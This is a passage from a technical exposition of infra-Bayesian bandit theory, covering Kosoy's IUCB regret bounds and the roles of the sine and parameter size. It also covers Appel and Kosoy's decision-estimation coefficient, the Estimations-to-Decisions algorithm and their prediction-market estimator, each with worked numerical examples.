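For the patient example, Kosoy calculates that S = 1, R is at most 12, D_Z = 10 and D_W = 5. The parameter space has ten dimensions for five unknown constants because each constant comes with an extra coordinate. Leaving out the constants and logarithms, the main term of the bound is

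12 × 10² × 5^(5/6) × √T ≈ 4,590√T

In the example above, the reward has a range of 1, so the regret over T rounds can't exceed T. The bound falls below T only after about 21 million rounds, or 1.75 million years at one round a month. Restoring only the known constants and logarithms in front of η multiplies the main term by about 170, which makes the required number of rounds far larger.

For problems with finitely many outcomes, Kosoy's thesis also gives a bound with √D_W in place of D_W^(5/6). This lowers the figure to about 7.2 million rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The exponent 5/6 comes from a general theorem about distances in high-dimensional spaces, and Kosoy doesn't know whether the regret has to depend on D_W at all.

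These figures describe what Kosoy has proved, and IUCB may learn much faster in practice. Proved bounds can have very large constants even for ordinary linear bandits. The thesis quotes an upper bound on regret of D√(3072 T (ln T)³) + 2 from Dani, Hayes and Kakade (2008), where D is the number of unknown parameters and rewards lie between −1 and 1. With ten parameters, this bound exceeds the largest possible regret until about 640 million rounds.

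Ordinary linear bandits also show that IUCB's bound isn't the best possible. They are linear robust bandits with S = 1, R at most 2, D_Z = D and D_W = 1, so Kosoy's theorem gives a regret bound of about D²√T. Dani, Hayes and Kakade's algorithm achieves about D√T, and they prove that no algorithm can do better except by logarithmic factors. With ten parameters, Kosoy's bound is about ten times too high and becomes useful only after about a hundred times as many rounds. Appel and Kosoy later used a different algorithm to reduce the D_Z² in the bound to D_Z.

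UCB, a simpler method, has a better guarantee for small versions of the patient example. If the doctor considers five doses of each of three drugs, there are 125 arms. The UCB bound from the previous section, with all its constants, falls below T after about 1,100 months. That is still too long for a patient, but far less than 21 million.

This method competes only with the best of the 125 combinations, so it works well only if the guaranteed value changes little between neighbouring doses. It also becomes impractical as the number of drugs grows, since ten drugs with five doses each give about 9.8 million arms. Kosoy's bound does not depend on the number of drugs, provided the five unknown constants still determine all the probabilities.

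### Faster learning when the laws are far apart

In Kosoy's thesis there is also a bound that grows with ln T instead of √T. It requires a positive gap between the laws, which works as follows. Suppose the learner follows an optimistic law whose maximin value is at least as high as the true one, but whose best arm is not a worst-case best arm under the true law. The gap is at least g if, in every such case, the mean outcomes that the two laws allow for this arm are at least a distance g apart. Nature then can't make the optimistic law look correct while it obeys the true one, so the learner soon discovers its mistake. The regret is at most

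Õ((R² S⁻² D_W^(5/3) D_Z⁴ / g) × ln T + D_Z² C)

The gap is at least g if, under each law, every arm that is not worst-case best gives a reward at least g below the maximin value, even at the best mean outcome the law allows for that arm. This condition fails in the explore-then-commit example, where one arm's expected reward is always 0.5 and the other's can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. If the second arm's range were 0.1 to 0.4, the condition would hold with g = 0.1.

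The bound applies to some finite games in which the learner sees its opponent's moves. If the learner has k moves and the opponent has m, the coefficient of ln T is about (km)^(17/3)/g, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Even with two moves each, this is about 2,600/g.

Many problems with infinitely many arms have no gap. In the dial game, the uniform distribution is possible under every law, so the distance between the sets of allowed mean outcomes is always zero. In the traffic example, a tiny change in the two constants can slightly change the best green phase, so two laws can have different best green phases even though they allow almost identical mean outcomes. For both problems, only the √T bound applies.

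## Which shapes of set make learning slow?

IUCB's regret bound grows in proportion to R × (1/S + 1). Both S and R measure how much a small error can grow when the learner compares outcomes with laws. Appel and Kosoy call them unusual because the classical theory of linear bandits has no similar quantities. Even a problem with few unknown parameters can have a bound too large to be useful if the shape of its sets makes R large or S small.

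### The sine

The solutions to a linear law's equations form a flat space, such as a line or a plane, which usually extends beyond the outcome space. The law's allowed means K_h(x) are the solutions that lie inside. For a solution p that lies outside, Kosoy compares its distance to the outcome space with its distance to the nearest allowed mean. The sine is the lowest value that this ratio takes or approaches:

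inf over p of dist(p, outcome space) / dist(p, K_h(x))

S is the smallest sine across all arms and all laws in the class. It can't exceed 1, because the allowed means are part of the outcome space. If the only solution is a single point inside the outcome space, as in a stochastic linear bandit, S counts as 1.

Suppose the outcome space is a disc of radius 1, and a law's solutions form a horizontal line at height h above the centre. The allowed means are the part of the line inside the disc, which extends √(1 − h²) to either side. The ratio is lowest just outside the disc, where it equals the sine of the angle between the line and the edge of the disc, which is also √(1 − h²).

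If the reward is the horizontal coordinate, the guaranteed value is −√(1 − h²), at the left end of the chord. The last column shows how much the guaranteed value changes if the line is 0.01 higher than the learner believes.

| Height h | S | 1/S + 1 | Change in guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.00005 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.25 | 0.008 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 8.1 | 0.14 |

At h = 0.99, the error about the worst case is 14 times as large as the error about the law.

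The factor 1/S + 1 comes from bounding the distance between the average outcome ȳ and the nearest allowed mean. Suppose ȳ is a distance d from the line, and p is the nearest point on the line. If p is inside the disc, it is an allowed mean, so ȳ is within d of an allowed mean. If p is outside, it is still at most d from the disc, because ȳ is in the disc. By the definition of the sine, p is then at most d/S from an allowed mean, so ȳ is at most d + d/S = (1/S + 1)d from that mean.

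For example, if h = 0.99, an average outcome 0.199 to the left of the centre and 0.98 above it is only 0.01 from the line, so it nearly satisfies the law's equation. But the nearest allowed mean is about 0.059 away, and the learner's average reward is 0.058 below the guaranteed value. The learner has to average over many rounds to notice such a small violation of the equation. Moving the line from the centre to h = 0.99 makes the factor about 4 times as large, so the bound guarantees the same regret per round only after about 16 times as many rounds.

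At h = 1 the line only touches the disc, so S is 0 and the bound gives no guarantee. Kosoy and Pathak exclude such laws by requiring a minimum value of S. If the outcome space has flat sides, like a triangle, the sine of a single law is never exactly 0. But a class of laws can contain lines that cross a side at smaller and smaller angles, so its S can be arbitrarily close to 0.

### The size of the parameter set

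R is the size of the largest parameter vector θ in the class. Kosoy measures the size of θ by its effect on the law's equations, F(x,θ,y) = 0. If an outcome vector y is not a solution, F(x,θ,y) has some nonzero value w. The size of w is the size of the smallest outcome vector that produces it, at the arm and law where that smallest vector is largest. The size of θ is the largest size of w that an outcome vector of size 1 can produce under θ at any arm.

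R therefore compares strong responses with weak ones. If the law has a single equation, a·y = 0, whose coefficients a depend on the arm and the law, then

R = (largest size of a) / (smallest size of a)

This ratio depends on how the designer writes the equations. For example, y₁ − θy₂ = 0 and 100y₁ − 100θy₂ = 0 have the same solutions. Using the first form for some arms and the second for others can make R up to 100 times larger without changing what any law allows. Multiplying a law's whole parameter vector by a constant has a similar effect. Kosoy therefore recommends the scaling that makes R smallest.

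Scaling can't remove every difference. Suppose there are as many parameters as outcome coordinates, and the coefficients at arm x are A_xθ for an invertible matrix A_x. The condition number of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, divided by the smallest. Kosoy proves that, with the right scaling, R is at most the largest condition number of any A_x. If this bound is close to 1, then at every arm, all changes in θ of a given size have similar effects on the equation. If it is large, then at some arm, some changes in θ barely affect the equation, so outcomes there reveal little about them.

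### Why a small S can defeat every learner

Kosoy's 2024 thesis constructs problems that are hard for any learner, so these factors don't only reflect a weakness in IUCB or its proof.

The problem for S has outcomes in a cone. The base of the cone is a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions, where m is at least 4, and the tip is at height 1 above the centre of the base. An outcome has a height and a position v, which is the point of the base directly below it. The arms are the unit vectors x in m dimensions, and the reward is x·v. Each law has an unknown unit vector u and a known small number α, and it requires the mean outcome to satisfy

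height = α(1 − 2u·v)

The height can't be negative, so u·v is at most 1/2. The arm with the best worst case is x = −u, which guarantees a reward of −1/2. The solution space is almost parallel to the base, and S is about 2α.

Nature can keep the learner's reward slightly below −1/2 without revealing u. It picks a small δ and almost always responds to arm x with the point v = −(1/2 + δ)x on the base, which gives the learner a reward of −1/2 − δ. To obey the law, nature must sometimes produce the tip of the cone instead, but with probability at most about 3α per round. If α = 1/T, there is at least about a 5% chance that the tip never appears in T rounds.

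Until the tip appears, each outcome is just the learner's own arm, reversed and shortened. The only thing the learner finds out is that x is not very close to −u, because nature's response would then break the law. "Very close" means within an angle of about 2√δ, so the learner has to search a sphere by trying one small patch at a time. The number of patches is of the order of δ^(−(m−1)/2). Nature can therefore choose a δ of the order of T^(−2/(m−1)) and expect the search to fail for all T rounds. The learner loses δ per round, so its regret is at least a constant times

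T^((m−3)/(m−1))

With m = 21, this is T^0.9. As m grows, the exponent approaches 1, even though R is 1 and there is only one equation. So no bound can be a fixed power of T below 1 times a factor that depends only on the dimensions, R and the range of the reward.

If a bound has the form f(1/S) × √T, then f must grow faster than (1/S)^p for every p < 1/2. IUCB's bound grows in proportion to 1/S, so the best possible dependence is between these two rates. This is consistent with the √T guarantee for a fixed problem, because if α stays the same while T increases, the tip almost certainly appears eventually and the lower bound shrinks toward zero.

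### Why a large R can defeat every learner

For R, Kosoy returns to the disc. The reward is now minus the horizontal coordinate. Each arm x is a unit vector close to vertical, and each law has an unknown unit vector θ close to horizontal. The mean outcome must lie on the line through the centre that is perpendicular to

θ + λ(x·θ)x

where λ is a large known number. All these lines go through the centre, so S is 1. The matrix that turns θ into this vector stretches anything parallel to x by a factor of λ + 1 and leaves anything perpendicular to x unchanged. Its condition number is λ + 1, and R is at most λ + 1.

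If x is exactly perpendicular to θ, the second term vanishes, so the line is nearly vertical and the guaranteed value is close to 0. If x is even slightly off perpendicular, the second term usually dominates. The line is then almost perpendicular to x, which makes it nearly horizontal, and the guaranteed value is close to −1.

The learner can't find the right arm by studying the wrong ones, because only arms very close to the right one reveal much about θ. Suppose λ = 1,000 and the learner's arm is 5 degrees from perpendicular to θ. Turning θ by one degree then moves the line by less than 0.2 degrees, compared with about 87 degrees if the arm is exactly perpendicular to θ.

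Nature exploits this by choosing between two points on the right-hand edge of the disc, 67.5 degrees above and below the horizontal. Both give a reward of about −0.38. Nature sets their probabilities so that the mean lies on the line, as the law requires. These probabilities depend almost entirely on x, which the learner already knows, and T rounds are too few to detect the slight influence of θ. The learner therefore has to try arms until one is within about 5√T/λ of perpendicular. Its regret is at least of the order of

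min(λ/√T, T)

For λ = T^(3/2), this is proportional to T. In any bound of the form g(R) × √T, g(R) must therefore grow at least as fast as R^(1/3), whereas in IUCB's bound it grows in proportion to R.

Both lower bounds describe rates of growth, and their constants are small. With λ = 1,000,000, T = 10,000, and arms and parameters within 10 degrees of their axes, the proved minimum regret is only about 11. The results establish that S and R matter, but not that a moderate-sized problem with an awkward shape will have high regret. Appel and Kosoy's improved bound still contains the full factor R(1/S + 1), so the gap in the exponents remains.

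### Laws that keep both quantities under control

Many natural laws have neither problem. In the traffic example, a solution with −0.1 trips to the beach is 0.1 outside the outcome space. Moving 0.1 trips from the cinema to the beach gives an allowed mean, which is also 0.1 away from the solution if distance is the largest change in any coordinate. The ratio of the two distances is 1, and the same calculation gives S = 1 for every light setting.

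Kosoy proves that if a problem has finitely many outcomes and the law allows some distribution that gives each of them a probability of at least q, then S is at least q. Each law in the dial game allows the uniform distribution over three outcomes, so S is at least 1/3. This bound is weak when there are many outcomes, because q can't exceed 1 divided by the number of outcomes.

S has a better lower bound, 1/n, when the law fixes the probabilities of n logically independent events, however many outcomes there are. Logically independent means that any combination of the events can happen, as with rain, a strike and a football match on the same day. The events may still be correlated, and the law leaves the correlations open. Since n such events need at least 2ⁿ outcomes, a problem with 1,000 outcomes can have at most nine of them, so S is at least 1/9.

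S is 1 if the law fixes the probability of a single event, or a single conditional probability such as the chance of a rash given a fever.

Laws with several conditional probabilities also have useful bounds on S and R if those probabilities form a chain. An outcome is then a sequence of n results, and the law may restrict the distribution of each result given all the earlier ones. S for the whole chain is at least the smallest S of any single step, however long the chain is. R for the whole chain is at most 2n times the largest R of any single step.

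The patient's symptoms form such a chain, with fever first, then pain, then a rash. Every step has S = 1 and R at most 2, so the chain has S = 1 and R at most 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. The earlier estimate of 21 million rounds used these values. Finite games in which the learner sees its opponent's move have the same values. Their chain consists of the opponent's move, which the law doesn't restrict, then the learner's move and the payoff.

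### Equations against inequalities

The cone problem also shows why linear robust bandits use equations. As α shrinks, the height of the mean outcome approaches zero and the tip appears even more rarely. In the limit, the law reduces to the inequality u·v ≤ 1/2, which allows a ball with one side sliced off. This set is convex, and m numbers describe it completely, yet Kosoy points out that no bound with a fixed power of T below 1 can cover these sets for every m. A small S therefore indicates that an equation is close to being an inequality.

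Sets defined by equations are closed under affine combinations: if two means are allowed, so is every point on the line through them that stays inside the outcome space. A convex set only has to contain the points between the two means. Suppose that nature gives one arm a mean outcome of a for a long time, and later a better one, b. With equations, the learner can extend the line from b through a and work out how much worse the outcomes could get. With a merely convex set, a might be the worst possible mean, or far worse ones might be allowed.

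The learner also finds out less about the parameters from an inequality than from an equation. If the law were u·v = 1/2, an average outcome v would leave only a thin slice of possible vectors u, and a few different averages could determine u. Under u·v ≤ 1/2, the same average rules out only the vectors that point too closely in the direction of v, and nature can choose v so that these vectors form a tiny patch of the sphere.

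The difficulty is especially clear when the learner sees only its reward and each law gives a lower limit on the expected reward. Such bandits often have poor regret bounds, which Kosoy attributes to the same kind of difficulty as in the cone problem, but the thesis gives no explicit case and doesn't explain the argument in detail.

The search on the sphere is easy to adapt, however. Take a stochastic linear bandit whose arms x and unknown parameter u are unit vectors in 21 dimensions, with rewards between −1 and 1. Replace its equation for the expected reward, x·u, with the inequality

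expected reward ≥ x·u

The best arm is x = u, which guarantees a reward of 1. Nature can give a reward of exactly 0.9 for every arm with x·u at or below 0.9. The learner then finds out only that u is not within about 26 degrees of the arm it tried. In 21 dimensions, a patch of that size covers about one part in 100 million of the sphere. If u is equally likely to point in any direction, the learner has at most about an 11% chance of trying an arm within that angle of u in 10 million rounds, so its expected regret is at least 890,000.

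With the original equation, a reward of 0.9 would be evidence about u in every direction in which x has a component. Regret over 10 million rounds would be on the order of 21 × √10,000,000, or about 66,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. More importantly, it would grow like √T, while regret under the inequality can grow like T^0.9.

Inequalities don't cause this problem when there are only a few arms, because UCB doesn't need to infer anything about one arm from another. With a continuum of arms, the learner needs feedback that shows how far nature's current behaviour is from the worst the law allows, as the lamp's colours do in the earlier example.

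## What decides whether a class of laws can be learned at all?

The sine and R describe only laws that consist of linear equations. A general answer needs a definition of learning that doesn't depend on the form of the laws.

### Learning in the long run

In the wider infra-Bayesian theory, the learner plays forever, and a reward that arrives t rounds from now counts γ^t times as much as one received now, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Multiplying the sum by 1 − γ keeps the discounted total between 0 and 1. A policy specifies what to do after every possible history. Its regret on a law is the highest discounted total that any policy guarantees under that law, minus the total that the policy itself guarantees.

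Learning takes time, so a learner that cares only about the next few rounds gains little from it. A class of laws is therefore called learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret on every law in the class tends to 0 as γ approaches 1.

Some classes aren't learnable because they contain traps. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* gives an example from the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. In one world, moving left in the first round leads to heaven forever and moving right leads to hell forever. In a second world, the directions are reversed. A policy that goes left with probability q has regret 1 − q in the first world and q in the second, so its regret is at least 1/2 in one of the worlds for every γ. Bandits don't have traps of this kind, because the same law applies in every round.

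A class of laws can be learnable in this sense even with infinitely many arms. Suppose the arms are numbered 1, 2, 3, …, and under law j, arm j always pays 1 and every other arm pays 0. Under law 100, a learner that tries the arms in order fails 99 times before finding the good arm. Its regret on that law is about 0.09 if γ = 0.999 and 0.01 if γ = 0.9999. For every j, the regret goes to 0 as γ approaches 1, so the class is learnable.

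A theorem connects this definition with priors. If a learnable class is countable, meaning that its laws can be numbered like the ones above, then it can be learned using any prior that gives every law a positive weight. For each γ, the learner uses a policy with the highest guaranteed total, averaged over the prior.

The proof compares the best policies for the prior with another family of policies known to learn the class. A finite number of laws carry, say, 99.9% of the prior's weight. Once γ is close enough to 1, the other family's regret on each of these laws is below 0.001. The remaining laws add at most 0.001 to its average regret, because regret never exceeds 1. The average is therefore below 0.002, and the same argument works for any smaller positive bound, so the average tends to 0 as γ tends to 1. The best policy for the prior has an average regret at least as low. Its regret on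 a single law is at most this average divided by the law's weight, so that regret also tends to 0.

If a law had zero weight, the policy could do arbitrarily badly on it without affecting the average. The theorem doesn't cover linear robust bandits whose parameters vary continuously, because no prior can give positive weight to each of uncountably many laws. The theorem shows that a learner with a prior succeeds whenever success is possible, but it doesn't identify the learnable classes or bound how long learning takes.

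### The regret a learner has to accept

In 2021, Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced the decision-estimation coefficient, which comes close to answering both questions for ordinary hypotheses, those with one distribution per arm. Appel and Kosoy start from the version in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* by Foster, Golowich and Han (2023).

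At the start of a round, the learner has a belief b, which predicts an outcome distribution b(x) for each arm x. It then draws an arm at random with probabilities p(x). If a hypothesis makes nearly the same predictions as b for the arms the learner is likely to draw, the learner will find out almost nothing from the outcome about whether that hypothesis is true. It should therefore choose p to keep its regret low under all such hypotheses. The coefficient is the lowest regret per round that the learner can guarantee under these hypotheses.

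"Nearly the same" refers to the Hellinger distance. For distributions P and Q over finitely many outcomes, its square is

Hel²(P,Q) = 1 − Σ √(P(y) Q(y))

where the sum is over all outcomes y. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no possible outcome in common. For two coins with chances of heads of 0.5 and 0.6, it is about 0.005. For n independent tosses, the sum in the formula is raised to the nth power, so it takes about 1/0.005 = 200 tosses to tell these coins apart with reasonable confidence.

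For ordinary hypotheses and a small number ε, the coefficient at belief b is

min over p of max over h of { V_h − E[v_h(x)] }, for hypotheses h with E[Hel²(b(x),h(x))] ≤ ε²

Both expectations are over arms x drawn from p.

Suppose a learner has ten arms and believes that each pays 1 with probability 0.5. Under each hypothesis, one unknown arm pays 1 with a slightly higher probability, 0.5 + Δ. The squared distance is about Δ²/2 at this arm and 0 at the others. Since any arm could be the better one, the learner does best by playing all ten equally often, which gives an average squared distance of about Δ²/20.

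Over 10,000 rounds, the learner can detect an average squared distance of about 1/10,000, so ε = 0.01. Hypotheses with Δ up to about 0.045 are too close to rule out. Nine rounds out of ten go to the wrong arms, so the coefficient is about 0.04, which gives a regret of about 400 over the whole game. That total is between the minimum of 16 that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's result implies for ten arms and the UCB bound of 971. It also grows at the right rate, √(kT) for k arms and T rounds.

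### What changes when hypotheses are sets

Appel and Kosoy make three changes to this definition. The first replaces the distance with a one-way version. If b(x) is a single distribution,

Hel²(b(x) → h(x)) = min over Q in h(x) of Hel²(b(x),Q)

This distance measures how far the learner's belief is from what the law allows. For example, if the belief gives success a probability of 0.5, its distance to a law that allows any probability in [0.4, 0.7] is 0. Its squared distance to a law that allows [0.6, 0.8] is about 0.005, because the closest allowed probability is 0.6.

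Measuring in the other direction would give a different answer, because the interval [0.4, 0.7] contains 0.7, whose squared distance from 0.5 is about 0.02. That distance reflects how wide a range of outcome probabilities the law allows, and it isn't evidence against the law.

Letting the belief assign a set of distributions to each arm doesn't make the problem harder. Replacing each set with its worst member leaves the guaranteed reward unchanged and never moves the belief farther from any law. Every law that counted as near still does, so the coefficient cannot fall. So some worst case has a belief with a single distribution per arm.

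The second change is to the learner's term in the regret. The original formula subtracts v_h(x), the guaranteed value of the arm the learner plays. But the actual outcome distribution may be better than the worst one in the set, and the learner then receives more than v_h(x). Appel and Kosoy instead subtract r_b(x), the expected reward of arm x under the belief b.

For example, suppose arms A and C from the earlier sections each give a reward of 0 or 1, and C gives 1 with probability 0.45. The loose law allows A a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and the tight law allows 0.5 to 0.7, so the maximin value is 0.45 under the loose law and 0.5 under the tight one. If the learner believes that A's current probability is 0.6, both laws fit this belief, and the learner can't tell which is true. It doesn't need to, because A's expected reward under this belief is 0.6, which is higher than either maximin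 value.

Now suppose the learner believes that A gives a reward with probability 0.42. Playing C is best under the loose law but has a regret of 0.05 per round under the tight one. Playing A would test the tight law, because the squared distance from 0.42 to that law's interval is about 0.0032, but each pull has a regret of 0.03 under the loose law. If ε² = 0.001, the learner needs to play A in just over 31% of rounds to raise the average squared distance above the cutoff. Only the loose law then counts, and the coefficient is 0.03 × 0.31, or about 0.009.

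This number is misleading if the tight law is true. The learner would then incur regret of about 0.059 per round, which the coefficient excludes because the law is just beyond the cutoff. Appel and Kosoy report that this was the main obstacle to adapting the earlier algorithm, which gave no regret guarantee for laws too far from the belief.

Their third change, the "fuzzy" coefficient, makes the cutoff soft. An imaginary opponent gives each law a weight w(h) ≥ 0, with a total of at most 1, and the coefficient is

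min over p of max over w of Σ w(h) × (V_h − E[r_b(x)]), subject to Σ w(h) × E[Hel²(b(x) → h(x))] ≤ ε²

A law whose average squared distance is 2ε² can have a weight of 1/2, so half of its regret still counts. In the example, the learner now does best by playing A in about 72% of rounds, and the coefficient is about 0.043.

A third version, the "offset" coefficient, has no cutoff and charges the opponent a price c for distance:

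min over p of max over h of { V_h − E[r_b(x)] − c × E[Hel²(b(x) → h(x))] }

The fuzzy coefficient is the minimum, over all c, of this quantity (or 0 if it is negative) plus cε². Here c sets the weight of information relative to regret. Below, dec_ε(H) is the maximum of the fuzzy coefficient over all beliefs.

### From estimates to decisions

The algorithm that uses the coefficient is called Estimations-to-Decisions. Foster and colleagues introduced it in 2021, and Appel and Kosoy adapt it to laws. It leaves the job of forming beliefs to a separate program, the estimator. In each round it does the following:

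1. Get the current belief b_t from the estimator.
2. Find the probabilities p_t that achieve the minimum in the fuzzy coefficient for b_t and the laws not yet removed.
3. Draw an arm from p_t, and pass the arm and its outcome to the estimator.
4. Remove every law whose squared distances from the beliefs so far, averaged over p in each round, add up to more than a limit β.

The estimator must meet two requirements, each with probability at least 1 − δ. The first is accuracy, which requires the sum in step 4 to be at most β for any true law. The second limits optimism, so the rewards the beliefs predict may exceed the expected rewards in the actual environment by at most α in total.

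Accuracy implies low optimism for ordinary hypotheses, but not for sets of distributions. Appel and Kosoy give an example in which a true law guarantees only that an arm pays at least 0.7. If the arm actually pays 0.8 and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9, its predictions fit the law perfectly. But if another arm reliably pays 0.85, the learner will stay on the first arm and earn 0.05 less per round than it could.

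Predicting each arm's past average isn't good enough either. Suppose nature holds an arm at 0.7 for 5,000 rounds and then at 0.3 for the next 5,000. The average falls only to 0.5 by the end, and the predictions exceed the actual rewards by about 1,390 in total. This excess grows in proportion to the length of the two periods. UCB can work with averages because the early gains offset the later losses in its proof, but they don't in the proof for Estimations-to-Decisions.

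Set ε = √(β/T). The maximin regret is then at most

R_T ≤ 2T × dec_ε(H) + α + 2Tδ

The proof splits each round's regret into two gaps. The first is between the predicted reward and the actual one, and it adds up to at most α across rounds. The second is between V_h and the predicted reward, and it is at most dec_ε(H) if the true law's squared distance in that round is at most ε². If the squared distance is m times ε², with m above 1, the law can still have a weight of 1/m, so the second gap is at most m × dec_ε(H).

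Accuracy limits how often m can be large. The squared distances add up to at most β, which equals T × ε², so the values of m add up to at most T. Raising every value below 1 to 1 adds at most another T, so the total is at most 2T. The final term, 2Tδ, accounts for the chance that the estimator fails one of its two requirements.

### An estimator that works like a prediction market

Appel and Kosoy's Robust Universal Estimator imitates a prediction market, where people bet on events and the odds serve as a forecast. Here the bettors are simulated, and the odds are the learner's belief. There is one bettor for each law, a pessimistic bettor, and a third kind that bets on a uniform distribution only to prevent division by zero. The laws' bettors start with equal shares of half the wealth, and the pessimist starts with almost all of the other half.

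After arm x gives outcome y, the bettor for law h has its wealth multiplied by

√(q(y)/b(y)) + Hel²(b(x) → h(x))

Here b(y) is the probability of y under the odds, and q(y) is its probability under the member of h(x) closest to the odds. If the odds lie inside the law's set, q equals b and the factor is 1, so this bettor stakes nothing. If the odds of success are 0.5 and the law allows only [0.6, 0.8], the bettor's wealth rises by about 10% after a success and falls by about 10% after a failure. This bet is fair at the market's odds, but if the law is true, successes come at least 60% of the time and the bettor's wealth grows by about 1.5% per round.

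The pessimist's wealth is multiplied by

1 + η × (predicted reward − received reward)

where η = √(ln 2 / T) for games of three or more rounds. It profits if the market keeps predicting more reward than the learner gets.

The program sets the odds so that the total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome, so the bettors can only win from one another. For each arm, it finds these odds by minimising a convex function. This function is a wealth-weighted average in which each law's bettor contributes 2 × Hel² and the pessimist contributes η × the predicted reward.

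No bettor can ever own more than the total. With |H| laws, the bettor for a true law starts with a share of 1/(2|H|), so its wealth can grow at most 2|H|-fold. Since it tends to grow whenever the odds lie outside the law's set, they can't stay outside for long. The pessimist's limited wealth restricts over-prediction in the same way. Appel and Kosoy derive

β ≤ ln(2|H|/δ) and α ≤ √T × (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ)))

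The bound on α holds in the limit as the uniform bettor's starting wealth approaches zero.

With 1,000 laws and δ = 0.01, β is about 12.2. If the law that allows [0.6, 0.8] is true, the odds can stay at 0.5 for at most about 2,400 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the predicted rewards can exceed the actual ones by at most about 470 in total. Doubling the number of laws adds only 0.7 to β.

The paper's online announcement, *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, compares this with Garrabrant induction, an earlier method that uses a market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Both methods set prices that stop any bettor from making unlimited profits. A reply under the announcement clarifies that the pessimist only keeps the market's predictions from being much too high for the environment the learner is actually in, and doesn't make the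 market predict the worst that the laws allow.

An infinite class has no finite list of bettors, so Appel and Kosoy choose a finite number of laws such that every law in the class is close to one of them. They enlarge each chosen law's sets to include all distributions within a small Hellinger distance. If some law in the class is true, the enlarged version of the chosen law close to it is also true, so the market can run on the enlarged laws. An ordinary hypothesis couldn't be enlarged in this way, because it specifies a single distribution rather than a set.

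### Which classes have a power law

Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some algorithm's regret over T rounds, on the worst law in the class, grows no faster than T^q for some q below 1. This is stricter than the requirement with discounting, because a single bound has to cover every law. The class in which one numbered arm gives reward 1 doesn't meet this requirement, since the learner's worst regret is about T for any number of rounds T.

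Suppose the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as ε^a for some power a > 0. If β grows only logarithmically, ε is roughly 1/√T, and the upper bound is about T^(1 − a/2). More generally, the regret of Estimations-to-Decisions grows no faster than T to some power below 1 whenever the same is true of α and β.

The lower bound starts from an environment that follows the worst belief b. By the definition of the coefficient, some law near b gives the learner high average regret at the frequencies with which it plays the arms in this environment. If the environment instead follows that law, and each arm's outcomes come from the allowed distribution closest to b, the learner sees almost the same outcomes. It therefore plays the arms at almost the same frequencies, so its average regret is almost as high.

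Over T rounds, the small differences in outcomes can change the learner's behaviour by an amount of order √(T ln T) × ε. The argument works only if this amount is smaller than the coefficient. If the coefficient is about ε^a, then ε^(1 − a) must be below about 1/√(T ln T), so ε must be much smaller than the 1/√T in the upper bound. A smaller ε also makes the coefficient smaller, which weakens the lower bound. If a = 1, no ε satisfies the condition.

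The table compares the two bounds in the three cases that Appel and Kosoy give, leaving out logarithms and the cost of estimation.

| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | does not apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The upper and lower bounds nearly match for ordinary hypotheses. Here they are far apart, but they still give the same condition for when learning becomes impossible. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, the lower bound's exponent can be made arbitrarily close to 1, so no algorithm has regret of order T^q for any q below 1. One such coefficient is 1/ln(1/ε). The upper bound would then be of order T/ln T if estimation is easy, so the regret per round would still fall to zero, but extremely slowly.

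Appel and Kosoy say that their bounds characterise power-law learnability in this sense. The positive half requires a good enough estimator, which the market provides if there are finitely many outcomes and the number of laws needed to cover the class grows no faster than a power of 1/ε.

The search on the sphere from the previous section shows how a coefficient can shrink slowly. Its laws require an expected reward of at least x·u, where the arm x and the unknown u are unit vectors in 21 dimensions. Suppose the learner believes that every arm has an expected reward of 1 − δ, for a small δ. Only arms within an angle of about √(2δ) of u conflict with this belief, and they cover a share of the sphere of order δ^10. If rewards are either −1 or 1, the squared distance at those arms is at most of order δ. So however the learner spreads its choices, the average squared distance is at most of order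 δ^11 for some u.

This is below ε² if δ is of order ε^(2/11), so the coefficient is at least of that order. The general lower bound then gives a regret of about T^0.89, slightly less than the T^0.9 from the direct argument, and the upper bound can't be better than about T^0.91. In m dimensions the power of ε is 4/(m + 1), which approaches 0 as m grows, so a class that includes these problems in every dimension has no power law.

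### A better bound for linear robust bandits

For linear robust bandits with finitely many arms and outcomes, however many, Appel and Kosoy prove that

dec_ε(H) ≤ 16 (1/S + 1) R √(D_W D_Z) × ε ln(1/ε)

for ε below 1/e², or about 0.135. The coefficient shrinks almost in proportion to ε, so the regret grows like √T apart from logarithms.

In the proof, the opponent reveals the weights it gives to the laws before the learner chooses p. A minimax theorem shows that this doesn't change the value of the offset coefficient. The learner can then draw a law at random according to those weights and play the arm that is best in the worst case under that law. If many laws conflict with the belief at their own best arms, an arm drawn this way usually reveals that many of the other laws conflict with the belief too. This can fail only if the laws conflict with the belief in unrelated directions, and a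 parameter space with D_Z dimensions has only D_Z of those.

The number of laws needed to cover the class grows roughly like (1/ε²)^D_Z, so β is of the order of D_Z ln T. Setting ε = √(β/T) gives a maximin regret of

Õ(D_Z (1/S + 1) R √(D_W T))

One factor of √D_Z comes from the coefficient and the other from estimation. Their product makes the bound linear in D_Z, the number of parameters, as in the best bounds for ordinary linear bandits, whereas IUCB's bound contains D_Z².

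In the patient example, ignoring constants and logarithms, this cuts the 7.2 million rounds from the thesis's bound for finitely many outcomes to about 72,000. But Appel and Kosoy state their constants explicitly, and with all of them included, the bound falls below T only after more than two trillion rounds. The improvement is in how regret grows with the number of parameters, and it doesn't yet give a useful guarantee for a problem of this size.

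### Games played in episodes

The same theory covers the episodic games that Tian and colleagues studied, if a complete plan for an episode counts as one arm. Appel and Kosoy obtain a regret of

Õ(H√(S³AT))

Here S is the number of states, not the sine, A is the number of moves available to the learner, H is the length of an episode and T is the number of episodes. The bound holds when nature can always keep the learner's expected reward for the rest of an episode at or below 1.

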